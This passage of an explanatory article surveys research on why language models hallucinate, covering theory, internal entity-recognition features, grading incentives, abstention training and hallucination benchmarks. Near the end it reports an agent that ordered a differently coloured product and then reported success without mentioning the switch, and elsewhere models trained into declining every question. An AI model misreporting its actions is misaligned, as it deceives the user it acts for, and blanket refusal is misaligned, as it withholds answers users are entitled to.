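With four people and 16, as in the experiment on the five language models, the lead is at least 0.5. With one person and 99, it is still about 0.1. Further training scales up all the logits together, so even a small lead can eventually produce a confident prediction.

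The proof has gaps that matter for real models. It assumes that attention stays fixed, and it shows only that training with separate matrices approaches a candidate for the smallest table, not that it always finds the smallest one. Real language models have separate value and output matrices, but they also have many layers, which the proof does not cover. The theory treats every name and answer as an unrelated symbol, so it can't explain why real languages were easier to learn than wrong ones.

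### Can training keep the correct inferences and drop the false ones?

Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, offer a possible explanation for why some inferences are correct and others false. They inserted thousands of words as X in "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of" and recorded the logits that Llama 3 models gave to cities and countries. A fixed set of weights predicted the country logits from the city logits with a correlation of 0.89. The weight from Shanghai to China was high, as it should be. But Indianapolis had a higher weight for India than for the United States, probably because the names look alike.

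These weights also helped predict what a model would infer from new facts. When the researchers taught a model which city someone lived in, it named the right country 54% of the time. After learning that a person lived in Indianapolis, it placed that person in India. The error for Helsinki was different. The city's highest weight was for Finland, but the model still answered "Sweden", a more common sibling term, because it had given Finland a much lower probability from the start.

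Peng and colleagues then replaced most of a model's layers with a much simpler network but kept its embeddings. After training on correct pairs of cities and countries, the network applied these pairings to new people 98% of the time. When they paired the cities with the wrong countries, this fell to 23%. The embeddings evidently made true links easier to learn than false ones. Larger Llama models also had more accurate weights between cities and countries, though not between chief executives and their companies. The same mechanism can therefore produce fewer false inferences in one model than in another.

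A Google DeepMind experiment tried to reduce the false inferences directly. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted one odd text at a time into a model's training, usually 20 to 40 times in a row. One text stated that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, a bright red. Afterward, the model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also applied the word to sand and human skin. Here a rare colour word replaces a common one, which is the reverse of writing "red" for "crimson".

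The researchers tested 1,320 texts with 12 key words, including "mauve" and "purple". A word spread most when the model had given it a low probability in the text, and little when that probability was above about one in a thousand. For low-probability words, three presentations of the text were enough to produce the effect.

Two changes to training reduced this spread. Rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually cut it by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in small Gemma and Llama models. Discarding the largest 8% of parameter updates cut it by 96% in PaLM 2. The models still learned the text in both cases, so they can store a fact without applying its key word to unrelated questions.

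That does not fully separate good inferences from bad ones. Sun and colleagues checked whether the models remembered the original text, but not whether they could still draw correct conclusions from it. A better test would teach a model that Raul lives in Paris, discard the largest changes, and then ask what language Raul speaks and which programming language Raul uses.

*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different shared cause. In this account, a chain of steps that a model follows often enough in training collapses into a direct link between the first step and the last. This shortcut is useful when every step holds, but it leads the model to a false conclusion when one fails.

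### Covering everything without errors

These experiments leave open whether some other program could generalise without such errors. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves a limit for any program that learns only from valid examples.

In this setting, a "language" is the set of all valid texts, which one can think of as all true statements. The learner is given a list of candidate languages and more and more examples from the real one. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid text it hasn't been given. It hallucinates if it can produce a text outside the language.

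An invented paint catalogue shows why the two goals conflict. The shades have numbers, and there are endlessly many true statements about each. The catalogue may end at shade 1, at shade 2 or at any later number, or it may never end. Any statement about a shade that doesn't exist is a hallucination. An opponent decides which true statements the learner sees, and when:

1. The opponent shows only statements about shade 1. The catalogue may end there, so a learner that meets both goals must at some point cover shade 1 and nothing else.
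2. The opponent then adds statements about shade 2 and waits until the learner covers exactly shades 1 and 2.
3. The opponent does the same with shade 3 and every shade after it.

If this goes on forever, the catalogue is the endless one, but the learner never settles on covering every shade because it keeps going back to guessing that the catalogue ends. If it instead assumed early on that the catalogue was endless, it would describe nonexistent shades whenever the catalogue did end.

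The theorem applies to every list of candidates from which no learner could eventually identify the real language, which includes most lists of interest. The original proof also required that a program be able to check whether the learner could produce a given text. Models that write one token at a time meet this condition, and later proofs removed it. On these lists, a learner that eventually stops changing still can't avoid all errors, even if it is allowed to leave out a finite number of valid texts.

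One of the theorem's two less realistic assumptions is that the learner never sees an example labelled as false. Kalavasis and colleagues note that with such examples, a learner can achieve both goals for any list of candidates. They see this as an argument for human feedback after a model's initial training. In the paint catalogue, a single statement about shade 8, labelled false because that shade doesn't exist, would rule out the endless version.

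The other assumption is that hallucination depends on which outputs are possible, not how often each occurs, so a model that would write one false sentence in a trillion counts as hallucinating. A separate theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala implies that a model whose probabilities match real frequencies must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Hu and colleagues point out that this holds only for certain classes of facts, and they list grading that rewards guesses as another cause of hallucination.

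### How much breadth an error-free learner can keep

Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) that a learner that gives up complete breadth can eventually stop making errors and still produce a substantial share of the valid texts. They later raised the guaranteed share to half, as *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) explains.

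The learner can't get credit for the remaining half because the opponent can show about half of the valid texts first, and repeating an example earns no credit. Even a learner that knew the language from the start would face this limit, so avoiding errors doesn't cause it. If the learner may write nine texts for every example it sees, the limit rises to 90%.

A learner with high overall coverage can still leave gaps. It might produce half of all true statements about colours but almost none about crimson. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage within every large region of a language. For some lists of candidates, the opponent can force any learner that eventually stops making errors to leave ever larger regions almost empty. When texts vary along several dimensions, as embeddings do, a learner that does as well as possible on one candidate language may have to do worse on another,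 in which case its designer has to decide which candidates matter most.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets errors continue as long as they are infrequent. A learner that errs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops making errors, but their share of its output shrinks toward zero. The paper proves that some collections of languages are learnable only if such errors are allowed. For any error rate above zero, some collection can be learned at that rate but at no lower one. For one collection, the opponent can prevent the learner from ever producing a valid text.

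These collections contain too many languages to put in a numbered list, so they don't contradict the guarantee of half. They do show that a higher error rate doesn't always help, because in some of them a learner can cover only a negligible share of the language no matter how often it is allowed to err. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether hallucination improves coverage in any collection.

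Allowing some errors can help a learner that has deadlines. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) ranks texts by how plausible or simple they are and counts a text only if the learner produces it in time. In the paint catalogue, a learner might have to describe shade 2 before it has seen any evidence that the shade exists. The paper proves that for some lists of candidates, no learner that eventually stops making errors can guarantee more than a negligible share of the texts on time, whatever the deadlines. A learner whose error rate only shrinks toward zero can still reach half if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a text's rank.

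The required error rate can be low. If the text with rank i is due by step i², the error rate after t steps has to stay somewhat above 1/√t, ignoring constant factors. The value of 1/√t is 1% after 10,000 steps and 0.1% after a million. Like the other theorems, this one describes the long run against the worst possible opponent, so it doesn't predict how often a chatbot will make errors.

### Marcus's case for a different way to generalise

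Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, agrees in *Humans versus Machines* that "the very process that LLMs use to generalize also creates hallucinations", but he thinks the fault lies in how these models generalise. He argues that they reconstruct likely wording without checking whether it is true, and that they would make some errors even with perfect training data. He expects better results from systems that have facts as a basic part of their design, and refers readers to his 2001 book for another way to generalise.

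That book, *The Algebraic Mind*, argues for systems that apply rules to variables and keep separate records of individual things. Such a system could store "crimson" and "red" as separate entries, along with a rule that everything crimson is red. The use of both words in similar sentences would not by itself make the system confuse them.

The theory of language generation supports a reply to Marcus, although it does not address him directly. As Kleinberg and Wei point out, the impossibility results hold even for a learner that can perform any computation, so they do not depend on its architecture. A program that learned explicit rules would have the same difficulty with the paint catalogue. It also couldn't tell from the 120 facts alone that living in Paris explains speaking French but being born in Brazil doesn't explain a choice of programming language. It would need counterexamples or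 knowledge about causes, and a language model could learn from those too.

This reply is convincing where the learner lacks information, but many substitutions have other causes. The system that wrote "Norway" had the evidence for "Tunisia" in its training text, and models often chose the wrong scientist even when they had learned both of the deciding facts. No theorem proves that these errors are unavoidable, so a better way of generalising might prevent them. The theorems also permit a system that answers only when it has a stored fact, because that system gives up breadth to avoid errors.

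Marcus's further claim that language models can't check their own work is harder to defend. In the scientist test by Hu and colleagues, longer reasoning removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors without any new information, but it hardly helped GPT-5.2.

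## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know a term

Similarity explains why a model that has learned little about "crimson" would write about "red" rather than soccer, but not why it answers at all when it could say that it doesn't know. Chatbots do sometimes say that they don't know, and researchers have traced part of what determines whether they answer.

### Signals for known and unknown names

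Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They had each model complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's internal vector at the last token of each name. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a vector into a sum of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Each feature is a fixed direction, and many correspond to an idea people can recognise. One feature was active almost only on known names of all four kinds, and another almost only on unknown ones. In sentences about Beatles songs, the known-name feature was active on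 "Yellow Submarine" and the unknown-name feature on "Turquoise Submarine". Both words of the invented title are ordinary, so the unknown-name feature must be detecting more than rare tokens.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added a large multiple of one feature to the model's internal vectors while the chat version read 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse to answer almost every question. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell much further when the researchers edited the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the unknown-name feature.

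In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer when the researchers boosted the known-name feature. In another, it declined to answer a question about a famous player when they boosted the unknown-name feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

These features also affect whether the model can recall a fact. Some parts of Gemma carry facts from the name to the position where the answer begins, and these parts draw less on unknown names than on known ones. Boosting the unknown-name feature made them draw less on known names too.

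Asking the model directly is less informative, because it leaned toward "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a certain film or player, even for unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature's activity would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

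### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When continuing a text, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When a user asked the chatbot which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of him.

In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because his name activates the suppressing features. It declines to answer for Michael Batkin because that name doesn't activate them.

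The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they boosted the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and once chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified". But boosting the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

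A model can wrongly suppress its default "I don't know" response when it recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by other people. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made Claude decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

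A half-known term may therefore be riskier than an unknown one. A model that recognised "crimson" as a colour but had learned nothing about how medieval dyers made it could be in the same position as Claude with Karpathy. The word would be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model would have to base its answer on something similar.

The kind of question matters too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 3,000 questions about made-up companies, landmarks, stars and other subjects. The questions covered 15 relations, such as the country a landmark is in. Using real examples, the researchers measured how well one simple formula per relation converts the vector for a subject into the vector for its answer:

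answer vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

Here W and b are numbers fitted to that relation. The better the formula worked, the more often the models answered a question about a made-up subject instead of refusing, with a correlation between 0.58 and 0.84 depending on the model. The formula works very well for landmarks and countries, and one model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States.

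One explanation is that such a formula turns any name, even a meaningless one, into an answer of the right kind. This would be another case where the same learning both helps and harms, because the models were also more accurate about real subjects when the formula fitted well. But Lu and colleagues found only a correlation. Some relations, such as those whose answers are countries, also have a few very common answers, which makes guessing easier, and the researchers could not fully separate the two effects.

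### Does the model detect that it lacks the fact?

An experiment from November 2026 suggests that some refusals have little to do with missing knowledge. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. On the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, the model was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never refused, so the recent date apparently triggered the refusals.

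Kazei also pushed the model's internal vector in a direction associated with refusing. Most of the wrong answers then began like refusals, typically with "As", but only about a third ended as refusals. In the rest, the model still gave an answer. Forcing the first word of a refusal, without changing the vector, worked equally well. In this model, the direction seems to control mainly how a reply begins.

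That is a reason for caution about the earlier results. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, so they could have counted a reply that opened with an apology and then gave an answer as a refusal. The problem may be smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where 87% of the refusals that Kazei started with a strong push ended as refusals.

### Why training on text produces guesses

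Training on text alone produces a model that guesses, so developers have to train chatbots to refuse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, explains the guessing by comparing the task of writing valid statements with that of recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The paper proves that

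share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × share of mistakes on the test − two terms that are usually small

An invented example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose half of the test is valid statements and half is errors. If the model rejects 30% of the valid statements and accepts 10% of the errors, it makes mistakes on 20% of the test.

- The accepted errors are a tenth of all possible errors, and each has a probability above 1/E. Together they must take up more than 10% of what the model writes.
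- The rejected valid statements account for 30% of the training text. If the model's probabilities match that text, about 30% of its own output must also consist of statements it would reject. Few of these can be valid, because valid statements are much rarer than errors and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly all of this 30% must therefore be errors.

The total is about 40%, or twice 20%. The two small terms account for the few valid statements in the second group and any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text.

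A model can do well on such a test if the statements follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow none, so a model that has never read someone's birthday cannot recognise the right date. For facts like these, Kalai and Vempala's limit depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training text, and the paper extends this limit to models that answer questions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is the same as in Turing's estimate for new word sequences. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because these appear often in the training text.

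Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove this limit, but the limit applies only to models whose probabilities match the text. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its output would match ordinary writing poorly. Kalai and his co-authors therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Later training can shift a model's probabilities away from those of the text so that it says "I don't know" more often.

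### How grading rewards a guess

Grading discourages models from answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth allowed partial credit.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right about how dyers made crimson. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the expected score of a guess is

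0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

"I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the expected score becomes

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and the model does better to decline. In general, with a penalty of L points, a guess is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Guess only above | Expected score at a 20% chance | Expected score at an 80% chance |
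|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

The Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* also compares models with students who guess in exams. It argues that since training rewards guessing, the puzzle is why models sometimes don't hallucinate. It also claims that a hallucinating model knows it is probably wrong. This claim is harder to reconcile with the Karpathy example, where features for known answers were active, and with Kazei, who found no distinct feature for confident wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B.

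*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) illustrates the argument about grading with two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

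Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model had a negative total and would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, this means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

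The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty stated, it improved the score of every model at every penalty. (When the penalty was zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

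### Training a model to decline

Developers can also use such a scoring rule in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The TruthRL method gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that declining therefore scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

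Training of this kind can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer at first, even when it was wrong. The researchers then gave it 1 point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Afterward, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A model could earn full marks under this rule by declining everything. According to the paper, Qwen3-8B didn't do so because keeping its correct answers required less change in its behaviour.

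Declining also loses some right answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding Qwen-3-4B for saying "I don't know" cut its wrong answers on medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model declined 41.0% of the questions and got the remaining 48.7% right. If it had answered every question before training, about 22 percentage points of wrong answers and 19 points of right ones became "I don't know". The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, decline every question, although it had been getting about half of them right when it was penalized for declining.

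On questions without answer options, the same training failed for the opposite reason. The model wrote "I don't know" so rarely that training had almost no examples to reward.

*KARL* (2026) describes how a model that starts declining too often can get stuck. The training method compares the model's replies to the same question with each other. If every reply is "I don't know", they all score 0, and there is no better reply to reinforce. The model then stops learning about that question, even if it could have learned to answer it.

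*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) objects to the case for penalising errors because training may never reach the behaviour that Kalai and colleagues show earns the best score. The paper's fix, which resembles an earlier method by Damani and colleagues, rewards both correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. The earlier method measures the accuracy of the stated confidence with the Brier score, the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer given with 20% confidence loses 0.2², or 0.04, while one given with 90% confidence loses 0.81. The reward for being right must outweigh the reward for accurate confidence, or a model could score well by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence.

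This repair addresses the objection in principle, because the model still produces answers to compare during training. A developer can then decide how much confidence an answer needs before users see it.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which studied a Polish model, warns that a system that declines to answer whenever a name seems unfamiliar will refuse most often for little-known people and places. It also found that suppressing refusals by changing the model's internal vectors was as easy as inducing them.

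### Search and its limits

Another objection is that the argument about grading will soon be irrelevant, because a chatbot with web search can look up what it doesn't know. Supplying the facts can help. In the scientist test by Hu and colleagues, the profiles removed nearly all the errors.

However, those profiles were certain to be about the right people, whereas a search may find nothing useful. According to OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, some questions have no answer that anyone could find. If "I don't know" earns no points, a model still scores better by guessing after a failed search.

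*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) finds this problem in models trained to search, because a reward based only on right and wrong answers never teaches them to decline. Its remedy sets the reward for declining separately for each question. An earlier version of the model answers the question several times to estimate p, its chance of being right. Declining then earns 1 − p, adjusted to limit the overall number of refusals. If p is 0.2, declining earns 0.8 and a guess earns 0.2 on average. If p is 0.7, declining earns only 0.3, so the model should answer.

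### How often current models decline

The best current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model should decline to answer when its chance of being right is below 50%. When the company launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

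Scores have risen quickly since then. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right answers and a net score of 67. The difference means that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong, which leaves about 9% that it declines or answers only in part. The same calculation works for two earlier models, using figures that Artificial Analysis published in spring and autumn 2026.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong answers as a share of all that were not right |
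|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The last row comes from a newer version of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than it looks. Most of the improvement came from greater knowledge, since the share of questions that the models declined or partly answered barely changed. When Fable 5.2 does not have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

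Other models decline to answer far more readily. The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

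## How often models answer about a different term than the one asked

A hallucination rate shows how often a model answers incorrectly, but not what the wrong answers describe. A model that fails a question about crimson may have made everything up, or it may have accurately described red. To count the second kind of error, researchers have to identify what each wrong answer describes, which is much harder than marking it wrong.

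Jung and Gonen (2026) made a partial count of this sort in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They compiled 62,411 terms and names that don't exist and asked 23 models about them. Nothing factual has been written about an invented term, so a model that describes one must get its description from somewhere else.

### Terms made from parts of real ones

The test contains 36,901 terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 names of events, creative works and places. A program made most of the terms by replacing half the words in a real term. Some of the replacements were blends. For example, the program joined the start of "enteric" to the end of "macromolecule" to get "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". It cut words at common prefixes and suffixes to keep the blends plausible.

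To create names, the program combined a frequent phrase with a rarer one. For example, it combined "Methods in", which begins many conference names, with "Intelligent Human" to get "Methods in Intelligent Human". *HalluLens* (2025) had earlier mixed the names of real animals, plants and medicines in a similar way, producing names like "Penapis lusitanica".

The researchers discarded 31,001 of the 109,573 candidate combinations because they already appeared in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. They searched for each candidate in four styles of capitalisation and rejected it if they found even one match. They then removed some of the names that reused the same phrase.

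Dolma contains little or nothing written after 2023, and a search for exact wording misses small variations. Jung and Gonen therefore ran two further checks on a subset of 2,260 terms and names. A model with web search classified 104 of them as real, and 156 had a variant that appears in Dolma. Leaving out either group hardly changed the results.

However, a phrase can be missing from billions of documents and still mean something. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor would probably take the phrase to mean a skin reaction to the drug. A model that stated this as fact would count as hallucinating, even though the guess is sensible.

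### How often models described them

The main questions were about whether a term exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was used to classify each answer as an abstention or not. Jung and Gonen defined abstention broadly to include expressing doubt, asking for more context, and answering a different question while saying so. Every other answer counted as a hallucination. In a check of 120 answers, Gemini's labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

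Six fairly small open models answered questions about all 62,411 terms and names. On average, they hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about whether a term existed and 33.4% of the questions about what it meant, so they must have explained many terms that they would have said did not exist if asked directly. Over all four questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The low rates partly reflect general caution, because the models that declined most often on invented terms also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

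The other 17 models answered questions about smaller sets. This table shows hallucination rates for some of the 23 models on the subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 5.6% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
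| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS (20B), low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, rarely answered that invented terms existed, but it explained about 42% of them when asked what they meant. It did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on seven of the eight combinations of question and set. Jung and Gonen did not test the leading models of late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 might do much better, since it gives far fewer wrong answers than most models when it can't give the right one.

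More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS. At the medium setting, its rate for the meanings of terms fell from 54.8% to 41.0%. But it didn't finish about a fifth of those answers, and the researchers left out the unfinished ones, so the two rates don't cover the same questions.

Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for a general Gemma model of the same size. SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated on 89.7% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for its general counterpart, an early Mistral model. BioMistral, another medical model, also did worse than that Mistral model. Perhaps legal training made the invented legal terms seem more familiar to SaulLM, but the test can't confirm this.

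Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, found an even wider spread between models. They gave 57 models 200 invented names in the style of bacterial species. Half the names contained a real genus or species word, as in "Mycobacterium ferrum". The models had to rate how much they knew about each species, or answer "NA" if the name wasn't real. They still gave a rating in 33.6% of cases. GPT-5-nano did so for 0.5% of the names, and a small Llama 3.2 model for 92%.

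### What the answers described instead

Neither set of rates shows whether a model invented a meaning or described a real term that resembles the one in the question. Jung and Gonen give an example of the second: a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" described the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins involved in cell death, without noting the switch.

To look for answers about a different term in the subset of 2,260, the researchers searched the hallucinated answers for the exact term in the question, ignoring capitalisation. It was missing from 3,656 answers. A program then picked out the phrase each of these answers seemed to be about and compared its spelling with that of the original term.

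The comparison used edit distance, the smallest number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Inserting a space turns "constantflow element" into "constant flow element", so their edit distance is 1. To make short and long terms comparable, one usually divides this number by the length of the longer text, here 21 characters, which gives 1/21, or about 0.05.

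| Hallucinated answers | Answers | Invented terms and names affected |
|---|---|---|
| Did not contain the term in the question | 3,656 | 1,093 |
| Of these, named something at a distance of 0.2 or less | 1,828 | 627 |
| Of the 1,828, named a form missing from Dolma | 1,501 | 521 |
| Of the 1,828, named a form found in Dolma | 327 | 106 |

In the 1,501 answers, the model had apparently changed the spelling of an invented term, but the result was not a documented term either. Counting the other 327 answers as hallucinations may be unfair. If "constant flow element" is a real term, a model that explains it when asked about "constantflow element" has arguably just corrected a typing error. Jung and Gonen calculated that counting all 327 as abstentions would lower the average hallucination rate by only 0.45 percentage points. This figure is an upper limit on how much such corrections inflate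 the hallucination rate, and it does not measure how often models switch to a different concept.

A small change in spelling can also change a term's meaning. "Hypothermia", a dangerously low body temperature, is only two edits from "hyperthermia", a dangerously high one, which gives a distance of 2/12, or about 0.17. The researchers read 97 of the 327 answers and judged that 54 were about the same concept as the term in the question and 29 were about a different one, but could not decide on the other 14.

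The researchers confirmed only those 29 swaps to a different documented concept, but there were probably many more. Edit distance works well for names that are nearly identical, such as those of invented Rust software packages. About 86% of these are within five edits of a real package, according to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026). But "crimson" and "red" are six edits apart, a distance of 6/7 (about 0.86), so a search limited to distances up to 0.2 would miss an answer that described red instead of crimson.

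Half of the 3,656 answers had a distance above 0.2. These would include swaps like the one just described, but they also include answers that openly announced the switch and answers where the program had picked out the wrong phrase. Jung and Gonen did not separate these groups and left that to future work.

Their search also misses any answer that repeats the invented term but describes something else. For example, a model could write that "entermolecule chemistry" is the study of radioactivity and nuclear processes, which describes nuclear chemistry. The 3,656 would not include this answer because it contains the term in the question. The researchers also don't report how many hallucinated answers they searched, so we can't calculate a rate even for the swaps they found.

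Silent substitution is easier to detect when a model acts on the user's behalf. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate mobile phones, describes an agent told to reorder a user's cream-coloured tumbler. The agent found the right product, noticed that cream might be out of stock and that "Rose Quartz" was selected, and placed the order anyway. It then reported that it had reordered the tumbler, without mentioning the colour. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a program can check for it by comparing the order with the request, whereas someone who asks what an unfamiliar medical term means has nothing to compare the answer with.

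### Similar terms that models offer openly

Switching to a different term does less harm if the user knows about it. Some answers in PhantomBench began with words like "You might be referring to" and then described a similar term. Jung and Gonen count these as abstentions because the user can decide whether the suggestion is right. They also count answers that guess a meaning from the parts of a term, if they are labeled as guesses, so a model that answered this way about "levamisole dermatitis" would not be hallucinating.

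A model may also reply that a term has no particular date of origin, while still treating the term as real. This answer counts as an abstention because it doesn't supply a date, but it is less reassuring because the user may come away believing that the term exists.

Abstentions can also contain false statements. The researchers read 64 abstentions and found 23 that made specific claims about related concepts. They checked these claims on the web and found something false or nonexistent in 11 of the 23 answers. In one of the paper's examples, Mistral was asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash". It answered that this wasn't a widely known incident, but then hallucinated a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport.

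Sixty-four answers are too few for a precise estimate. These errors don't affect the hallucination rates in the table of models above, because the judge decided only whether a model had abstained. A model that declines to describe an invented term and then gives false information about a real one is scored the same as one that only says it doesn't know.

### Whether closer terms draw more answers

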